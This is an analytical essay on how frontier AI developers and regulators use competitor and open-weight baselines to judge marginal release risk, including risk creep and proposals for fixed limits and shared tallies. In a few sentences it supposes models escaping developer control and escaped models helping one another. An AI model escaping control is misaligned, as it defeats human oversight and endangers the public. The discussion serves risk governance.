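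The research threshold may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. It is unclear whether the filing already triggers the appendix, because the appendix also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop".

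Opinions of the rewrite differ. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whose criticisms appear in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

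### The EU Code of Practice and California law

Public rules also use baselines but are more selective about which comparisons count. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Its Commitment 6 asks signatories to protect their weights from theft, but exempts any model that is less capable than one anyone can download. The reasoning is the same as Google DeepMind's. A model that only equals the best open-weight model still needs protection. Williams and colleagues conclude that the Code seems to permit comparison with open models for security, but that it is less clear whether a developer may use competitors as a reason to weaken safety measures such as filters.

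The Code also has a category of "similarly safe or safer" models. A new model qualifies if, compared with a safe reference model, it scores no higher on relevant tests, raises no materially different risks, and has no known features that would make it more dangerous. The signatory can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise expects. The signatory must have no reasonable grounds to consider the reference model's risks unacceptable, and must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. A dangerous open-weight model could not serve as the reference, even if it were widely downloaded.

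California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. The Act excludes risk from information that a model outputs if the public can get substantially the same information from a source other than a foundation model. To claim this exclusion, a developer can cite a textbook or a website, but not a rival's open-weight model. The exclusion covers only information, so it would not apply to a cyberattack that a model carried out itself. It is also becoming harder to apply, because a website may contain text generated with a foundation model.

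An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a different baseline. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than the large, expensive models that the bill covered. A smaller open-weight model could have counted as such a source.

Companies keep these legal tests separate from their own. Anthropic says its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense and that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for the California law and the EU Code, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. A competitor's release could therefore allow OpenAI to relax a safeguard under its own framework without changing which information California treats as publicly accessible.

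### The argument from available rival models

The reasoning behind the company clauses can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A rival model that is already available can help with the harm at least as well as the new model.
2. The rival's safeguards are no stronger than the new model's would be.
3. Attackers know about the rival and can switch to it.
4. An attacker who uses both models can do no more than an attacker who uses one.
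5. Therefore, releasing the new model adds little risk.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If the premises are independent and a developer is 80% sure of each, it should be only 41% sure of all four. The errors would probably be related, so the true figure might be higher, but a developer can find each premise plausible and still have a weak argument.

Companies struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities, so it is hard to establish that a rival's model is as capable. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have only press releases and model cards, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Overestimating the rival is the dangerous mistake, because the company would then lower its safeguards to match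 a threat that doesn't exist. Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, probably underestimated the rival models in their gpt-oss comparison, because they didn't fine-tune those models. Their comparison is also easier to check, because anyone can download an open-weight rival and rerun the tests.

Comparing safeguards is harder still when the rival model is closed. Its owner may keep some protections secret, and outsiders can't learn everything the owner did before release from the model's answers. Two companies can also achieve equal protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues say companies seem to lack rigorous ways of judging their own safeguards, let alone other companies'. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the rest of the industry's and share enough information, publicly or privately, to allow comparison. Most of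 this difficulty disappears with an open-weight rival, because anyone who downloads it can run it without its safeguards.

The premises about capability and safeguards are therefore most likely to hold when the rival is an open-weight model. Those about attackers' behaviour are more doubtful. Williams and colleagues rate it questionable that attackers know which model would help them most. Attackers might use a famous but less capable model, and would then benefit if its owner lowered its safeguards. Switching models is usually easy, but moving from a company's website to a downloaded model can require hardware and technical skill.

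In a hypothetical group of 100 would-be attackers, 40 already use the best open-weight model and have a 10% chance of success. The other 60 have only internet search and a 2% chance, so the expected number of successes is 5.2. A well-known company then releases an equally capable model that is easier to set up, and 30 of the 60 start using it. The expected number rises to 7.6, an increase of nearly half, even though the two models would get the same score on every test. If all 100 had already been using the existing model, the release would not have changed the total.

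OpenAI's requirement to acknowledge publicly that it has relaxed its safeguards could alert attackers to a competitor's dangerous model, because the announcement would have to explain that the model is less well protected. The premise that attackers know about the rival model would then be more likely to be true, but only because of the announcement.

Williams and colleagues think using two models together probably adds something, and cite the experiment in which Jones and colleagues paired closed and open-weight models. Two open-weight models with the same strengths might add little to each other, but models with equal average scores often have different strengths. In the invented case, if 20 of the 40 original users run both models and their success rate rises from 10% to 14%, the total rises to 8.4, more than 60% above its starting value.

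The argument from rival models concerns deliberate misuse, where one good model may be all an attacker needs. It barely applies to accidents or to the danger that a model escapes its developer's control. A model that gives bad health advice or encourages people to harm themselves does more damage the more people use it, so a second such model adds more victims. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of two independent models escapes is almost 2%, and Williams and colleagues warn that escaped models might also help each other.

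### What one developer's restraint can change

The best reply to these objections is that no developer can withdraw a competitor's model. Once attackers have a capable open-weight model, a second developer that withholds an equally capable one does little to limit them, and it gives up the research, scrutiny and defensive uses that a release would have allowed. A company can therefore reasonably question why it should hold back.

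This reply is strong when the rival's weights are already public, because the relevant comparison is then with existing open-weight models. It is weaker when the rival is closed, because its owner can still add a filter or withdraw the model. It fails when the rival has only been announced or expected. Suppose two companies each have an unreleased model, and releasing either or both would lead to ten successful attacks a year. Each company expects the other to release, so it estimates its own marginal risk at zero, and both release. Each estimate is correct given the other's release, but the two add up to zero while the absolute risk is ten attacks a year. Anthropic's 2024 clause, which covered a competitor "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, made this mistake easy to make.

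Restraint can accomplish more before a dangerous ability becomes available. In Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He called the delay substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and he put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. A delay of that length does not stop a competitor from catching up, but it gives defenders and regulators more time, because the weights of a model that doesn't yet exist cannot be in circulation.

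The reply also treats keeping an ability out of the world as the only purpose of safeguards. A closed model's filters still stop attackers who would have used only that model. Keeping the filters is usually a smaller sacrifice for a company than withholding the model, so they may be worth keeping even if withholding it would be futile. An open-weight developer lacks this middle option between unfiltered release and withholding.

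Finally, Williams and colleagues warn that if companies define risk relative to their competitors, the least responsible company can set the standard for everyone, because one company's decision to drop a safeguard gives the others a reason to do the same. A developer that holds back can't remove a rival's model, but it avoids giving other companies another reason to lower their safeguards.

### A new railway and a careless laboratory

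European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, the French initials for "globally at least as good". Under this principle, a new system must not be "more dangerous than the existing state of the art". An open-weight developer that shows its model is no more dangerous than the best one already available seems to meet the same standard.

The comparison holds in that both rules judge something new against what people already have, and neither demands perfect safety. But a reference railway has normally been through regulation, and its accident record is known. The Code's safe reference model resembles it more closely than a rival's unregulated release does. A new railway also often replaces an old one or takes some of its passengers, while an old model remains available after a new one is released. And as railways get safer, the rule becomes stricter for the next one. With AI, the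 comparison is with the most capable model that attackers can get, so as that model improves, the same wording permits more dangerous releases.

The transport principle also does not support clauses that let a company weaken existing protections. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

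Suppose a laboratory works with dangerous viruses, and its poor safety gives it a 1% chance of a serious leak each month, or about 11% over a year. If a second laboratory is just as careless, the chance of at least one leak over the year is about 21%. The first laboratory's director would be wrong to conclude that improving safety would make little difference, because the second laboratory's carelessness does not reduce the harm that a leak from the first would cause.

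The analogy fits accidents and loss of control, where each model is a separate source of danger, better than it fits theft and misuse. If a thief can already take a sample of the virus from one unlocked freezer, a second unlocked freezer gives him little, unless he did not know about the first. Open-weight misuse is closer to the unlocked freezer than to the leak, so the argument from available models has some force there.

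Williams and colleagues note that when several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk of one more to be fairly low, whereas a new pathogen would raise new dangers. But each laboratory must still follow strict regulations, even when the virus is familiar. Similarly, a company with a closed model can offer an ability that others already offer while maintaining its own safeguards, but a developer that publishes weights cannot.

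## Baselines that move as open models improve

When a developer compares each release with the best open-weight model already available, the comparison gets easier to pass every time another company publishes a better model. A model that would have looked like a large advance in mid-2025 can look like a negligible one a year later, although it would help an attacker just as much. A moving baseline measures how much a single release adds, but not how much all the releases have added together.

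### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper by Jide Alaga and Michael Chen that others cite as *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, distinguishes two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline stays fixed at a chosen date, while a post-AI baseline changes to include each new model. The label "pre-AI" is loose, since the paper's example is the technology of 2023, which already included some capable AI.

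Suppose the best model of 2023 scores 20 on a test, today's best open-weight model scores 57, and a new release scores 60. The new release is 40 points above the 2023 model and 3 points above today's best open-weight model.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a stricter pre-AI baseline, with no language models at all. It notes that scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control have no such baseline, because they can't happen without AI. For these scenarios, the marginal risk of AI as a whole equals the absolute risk.

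Alaga and Chen reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had already noted that it can also be unclear whether the baseline includes the company's own earlier models or only its competitors'. If a company counts its own, it can raise the baseline by publishing a model slightly better than the best rival and comparing its next model with that one. By repeating this, it never has to report more than a small increase.

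Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last is by far the hardest, because no single developer controls aggregate risk.

### Ten releases of three points each

In a hypothetical example, the best open-weight model scores 40 on a 100-item test of a dangerous skill. Ten developers then release one model each, one after another, and each model scores 3 points more than the best open-weight model before it. All ten apply the same rule, that a lead of less than 5 points adds little risk, so all ten releases pass.

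| Release | Score | Gain over the best open model before it | Gain over the starting model | Chance of completing a five-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | | | 1.0% |
| 1 | 43 | 3 | 3 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 55 | 3 | 15 | 5.0% |
| 8 | 64 | 3 | 24 | 10.7% |
| 9 | 67 | 3 | 27 | 13.5% |
| 10 | 70 | 3 | 30 | 16.8% |

The tenth model scores 30 points above the starting model. If the developers had agreed at the start on a limit 25 points above that model, the eighth release would have stayed just below the limit and the ninth would have crossed it, even though the ninth gained no more than any other release.

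The last column treats the score as the chance of success at each of five necessary steps, as in the earlier calculation. An attacker who always uses the best available model goes from about one success in 100 attempts to about one in six. No single release multiplies the success rate by more than 1.44, but together the releases multiply it by 16.

A rule based on percentages would make things worse. The first release raises the success rate by 44%, which is less than half a percentage point. The tenth raises it by 24%, which is 3.3 percentage points. A developer that allowed relative increases of up to 25% would therefore reject the least harmful release and accept the most harmful one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* makes the same point by noting that a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks, and it recommends expressing marginal risk as an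 absolute amount.

Noise makes the accumulation harder to see. On a 100-item test, the margin of error on a 3-point gap is about 14 points, so each of the ten developers could truthfully report that its model was within noise of the one before. By the fifth release, however, the total gain over the starting model is 15 points, which the same test can detect.

The example simplifies in ways that favour the argument. It assumes that every release takes the lead, but a model that only ties with the leader adds nothing to the total. If two developers publish models in the same month, each scoring 3 points above the same predecessor, the best score rises by 3 points, not 6. The total also measures skill on a proxy test, so it would overstate the danger if something the test doesn't cover, such as skilled handwork, still stopped most attackers.

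The baseline can also rise in a single large step. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. If a developer had published an untested model that scored 60 at the start of the example, careful developers could have released anything up to 64 and truthfully reported a small marginal risk. The rise is permanent because nobody can withdraw open weights.

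### How fast the open baseline moves

Researchers usually describe the position of open-weight models by their lag, meaning how many months earlier the best closed models performed equally well. Epoch AI estimates this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Britain's AI Security Institute measured the lag on cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for the same field. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) give a broader figure in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed scientific review.

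| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General capability | 3 months on average, a gap of about 7 index points |
| Bengio and colleagues, November 2025 | General capability | Less than a year, and shorter than before |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average, a gap of 8 points |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months, against 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
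| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

It's unclear from these figures whether the gap is closing. AISI found that it narrowed in cybersecurity, while Epoch AI's two general estimates suggest that it widened, but only by a month. The two cyber estimates use different tests and models (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in July, GLM-5.3 in October), so the later figure doesn't show that open models have fallen further behind.

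The choice of tests may matter more than any trend. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models, which is almost twice as large on private benchmarks. A four-month lag on public tests could be nearly eight months on private ones. Part of that difference may arise because private testers, to keep their questions secret, often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions.

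If open models stay six months behind closed ones, they are improving just as fast, so a developer that uses them as a baseline has a baseline that rises as fast as the frontier.

Closed models also allow a rough comparison between the open-weight models that OpenAI used as baselines in mid-2025 (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and the leading open models of late 2026. On AISI's figures for 2025, the leading open models of that summer performed on cyber tasks like closed models released between autumn 2024 and the start of 2025. On Epoch AI's figures, GLM-5.3 performs like the best closed models of early 2026. The open baseline has therefore advanced by more than a year of closed-model progress in little more than a year.

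In 2025, o3 could not get through OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. A year later, Kimi K3 completed a full simulated attack, although on a different network. The best open-weight model of 2026 has probably overtaken the closed model that OpenAI used in 2025 as an upper bound on what attackers could get.

Open-weight models are still far behind the leading American models on ExploitBench, a test built from 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32% in July 2026, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, they will reach that level between November 2026 and February 2027. Nine releases could close the 44-point gap with gains of less than 5 points each.

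A post-AI baseline may by now include models that OpenAI would call dangerous. OpenAI began treating its closed model ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. If open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by less than a year, as they generally do, open-weight models of similar ability would have appeared by mid-2026. A developer could then report no gain over the best open-weight model even though that model is itself High. Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might reach the High level if capabilities kept growing at a similar pace.

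### Risk creep, the boiling frog and the race to the bottom

Wallace and colleagues warned in the gpt-oss study that a series of releases could reach High or Critical levels without any clear jump. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

Williams and colleagues use the image of the boiling frog to describe companies weakening their safeguards a little at a time because each judges its own contribution to be small. This is slower than a race to the bottom, in which companies copy a rival's weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues expect a public backlash to come later if the risk grows gradually, though researchers or journalists might still notice the trend, especially after a visible incident.

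Risk creep is the process that matters most for open-weight releases, because an attacker can remove most safeguards from a downloaded model whatever its developer decided. The race to the bottom can still affect what developers do before release, since a developer that sees a rival skip worst-case testing without consequences has less reason to do its own. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) describes something close to this. It reports that OpenAI tested gpt-oss against a "moving target" with no outside oversight, and that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

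Ziosi and colleagues add that when companies have no shared baseline and measure themselves against one another, they can create a false sense of safety while the absolute risk rises. Tse and colleagues take their warning about successive releases from the International AI Safety Report 2026.

The number of warnings makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because they largely repeat one argument. Ziosi and colleagues take the boiling-frog argument from Alaga and Chen, whom Williams and colleagues also cite, along with the Frontier Model Forum. The argument is arithmetically sound but doesn't show how much harm has accumulated. The rise in open models' test scores is well documented, but trials with novices gave such different results that it is unclear how much of that rise reaches people who would misuse the models. Still, some of the warnings come from organisations with a reason to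 play the problem down. OpenAI was defending a release, the Frontier Model Forum speaks for companies whose policies take rival models into account, and Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, publishes open-weight models.

### The case against a fixed baseline

Freezing the baseline at the starting model attributes to developers risk that others created. In the example, the ninth developer's model scores 27 points above the starting model, but the developer contributed only 3 of those points. A limit of 25 points would block its release but allow the eight before it, whose developers each contributed the same amount. The ten models' gains over the starting model (3 + 6 + 9 and so on up to 30) add up to 165 points, although the best available score has risen by only 30. The gains measured against the post-AI baseline add up to 30, so that baseline is the right one for working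 out how much each developer added.

A static historical standard may also put a careful developer at a disadvantage to careless ones for no benefit. The Frontier Model Forum says that such a standard could handicap a developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that the developer might be unable to keep to it without industry-wide standards.

Fixed baselines also go out of date as threats and defences change. Tse and colleagues argue that the same capability can be above or below the danger threshold depending on how resilient society is when the developer releases the model. If companies that sell synthetic DNA started screening every order, a biology score that was alarming in 2023 would be less alarming. Once a model has crossed a fixed limit, the limit no longer helps with decisions about later models. After the ninth release, a developer whose model scored 66 would fail the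 test even though releasing it would add nothing.

The most serious objection to a fixed baseline is that it can't show whether withholding a release would prevent harm. Suppose 50 people a year attempt the five-step attack with the best open-weight model. The ninth release raises the expected number of successes from 5.4 to 6.8 a year. Withholding it prevents about 1.4 successful attacks every year if nobody else publishes an equal model. If another company publishes one three months later, withholding it prevents about a third of one attack in total. The model is 27 points above the fixed baseline in both cases. To distinguish them, the developer has to estimate whether and when a competitor will publish an equal model.

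*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies counted the systems they expect from competitors in their baselines, each might behave recklessly partly because it believed the others would.

An exchange on LessWrong shows how small one developer's marginal risk can look. *Marginal risk is BS* attacks the concept for justifying unacceptable risk-taking. It argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A reader replies with a counterexample of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing the bad outcome. The total risk is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Without one of the developers it would be 96%, so each developer's marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total.

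Both sides have a point, because the answer depends on how large the risk is. If each developer's chance were 1% instead of 80%, the total would be 3.0%, and removing one developer would cut it by a third, as the post says. At 80% each, the total is 99.2%, and every developer can truthfully claim that its own part is tiny, but that claim is least comforting when the total is so high.

The objections show that a developer can't use a fixed baseline to measure what its own release adds. They don't remove the need to know how high the total has gone, and most of the proposed remedies add to the post-AI comparison rather than replace it.

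### Reporting both baselines, with dates

A developer can go further than Alaga and Chen ask and report both baselines, so that neither comparison misleads readers. The ninth developer in the example would report that its model is 3 points above the best open-weight model now available and 27 points above the best one available at the start.

Open-weight models are unusually good reference points because their weights don't change and nobody can withdraw them. An assessor in 2030 will still be able to run DeepSeek R1-0528, whereas a company can retire a closed model at any time. An old model's score may still rise as people find better tools and tuning methods, so an assessor should publish both its original score and its score with current methods. The difference shows how much attackers have gained from better methods without any new model release.

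The leading open-weight model changes within months, so a developer who uses it as a baseline should report its name and version, the test date and the settings.

The date can also show how a developer timed its release. A company whose model leads the best open-weight model by 12 points can wait until a rival publishes a stronger one, then release with a lead of 2. Waiting is harmless, and even helpful, if the rival was going to publish anyway, because attackers get the ability no sooner. But if several companies each hold back a strong model, the first to publish makes the others' releases look marginal. Readers who see only the final comparison will not know that the others waited.

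Reporting both numbers takes little effort and makes the accumulation visible, but it doesn't stop a developer from releasing the model, so someone still has to decide how large the second number may become.

### A fixed limit beside the marginal test

Wallace and colleagues advise considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. In practice, this means a release must add little to what is already available, and the resulting total must stay below a limit. In the example, the ninth release would pass the first test but fail the second.

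Nuclear regulation offers a way to combine absolute risk limits with marginal risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite the British rule that a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the general principle is to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An open-weight developer could release freely below this middle band, use marginal risk and benefits to decide cases within it, and hold back above it even if the marginal risk was zero.

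The comparison is imperfect because each nuclear plant has its own limit, while the limit on open-weight models would apply to the total from all developers. AI developers also lack numbers like the nuclear industry's. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, as Williams and colleagues note, which makes their probability hard to estimate. A developer would have to state the limit as a test score, which is only a proxy.

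The limit would also need a safety margin, because nobody can recall a published model. If better tools and tuning could add 5 points to a published model within a year, developers who want to keep the total increase below 25 points would have to stop at 20. The seventh release, 21 points above the start, would already exceed that. The margin also has to allow for attackers who combine models.

A developer that stops an open release can still give people access to the model. Tse and colleagues propose a restricted release for yellow models, which can mean giving access to vetted researchers or offering an interface while the developer evaluates whether to publish the weights. Özcan and colleagues propose stricter conditions for more capable models, and think that some weights might eventually go only to verified users for approved purposes.

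A limit set by one developer restrains only that developer. It still gives the company a rule other than releasing a model because others have released theirs, and if the limit is public, outsiders can hold the company to it. METR asked about OpenAI's limits for biology and found that they were not public.

### Retesting before and after release

Tse and colleagues want developers to retest a model after material changes, including new training data, a new architecture, new tools or a different way of releasing it. Retesting stops a developer from applying an old safety result to a changed model. They also want developers to review periodically whether cumulative capability trends have shifted the appropriate threshold for release. A threshold chosen when open models were weak may be wrong once they are strong.

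Developers should also retest models they have already published, since outsiders keep improving them. Suppose a model scored 43 on release and reaches 49 a year later with better tools. A competitor's new model that scores 52 then adds 3 points over the retested baseline, rather than 9 over the original score. The retest makes the new release look less dangerous, but it also shows that attackers already have access to more capability than was previously recorded. Assessors should therefore report the higher total alongside the smaller marginal figure.

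This matters most for models that score low because unlearning methods removed knowledge after training. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these methods.

The developer can do little about the original release if retesting finds a problem, but the results can still give defenders some warning. Tse and colleagues accept that the wider ecosystem has to respond when a published model turns out to be over a red line, and Wallace and colleagues likewise call for investment in technologies that make society more resilient. Alaga and Chen's advice to prepare early applies especially here, since the preparation has to happen before the model is released.

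### A shared tally across developers

Each developer can measure how much risk it adds, but someone also has to track the total. Williams and colleagues think slow accumulation of risk is especially plausible when no regulator or other body does this. Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to measure risk so that companies can be compared and accumulation across all of them can be detected. They assign this work to developers, outside evaluators, standards bodies and intergovernmental organisations. They class the problem as a shortcoming in implementation, which suggests that they see the difficulty as more organisational than scientific.

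A tally would record each open-weight release's date, its score on a common set of tests after worst-case fine-tuning, and its gains over the previous best model and over a fixed starting model. Some of this data exists. AISI has tracked the cyber capabilities of open and closed models since 2023, and Epoch AI keeps dated scores of general ability. The worst-case fine-tuning is missing, and a government institute could do it just for the few models that take the lead.

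Tests measure improvement less well as scores approach 100, which would make the total appear to level off. Running some models on both the old test and its replacement can link the two on a common scale. CAISI already fits one ability scale across several tests.

Publishing the tally would help attackers who don't know where to look, because it would show which downloadable model is best at dangerous work. The institute could publish bands instead of scores and leave out the names of the tests, but the tally would then be harder to check.

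A shared limit would also make developers compete for the remaining room. In the example, eight releases use up 24 of the 25 points, and the ninth developer gets nothing. Companies that expect this will hurry to publish while there is room, which is what the limit should discourage. One answer is to count a release against the limit only if it raises the best score, and to require outside testing for any release that does, so that a company gains little by being early. That would need an authority with power over every developer of leading open-weight models, across countries.
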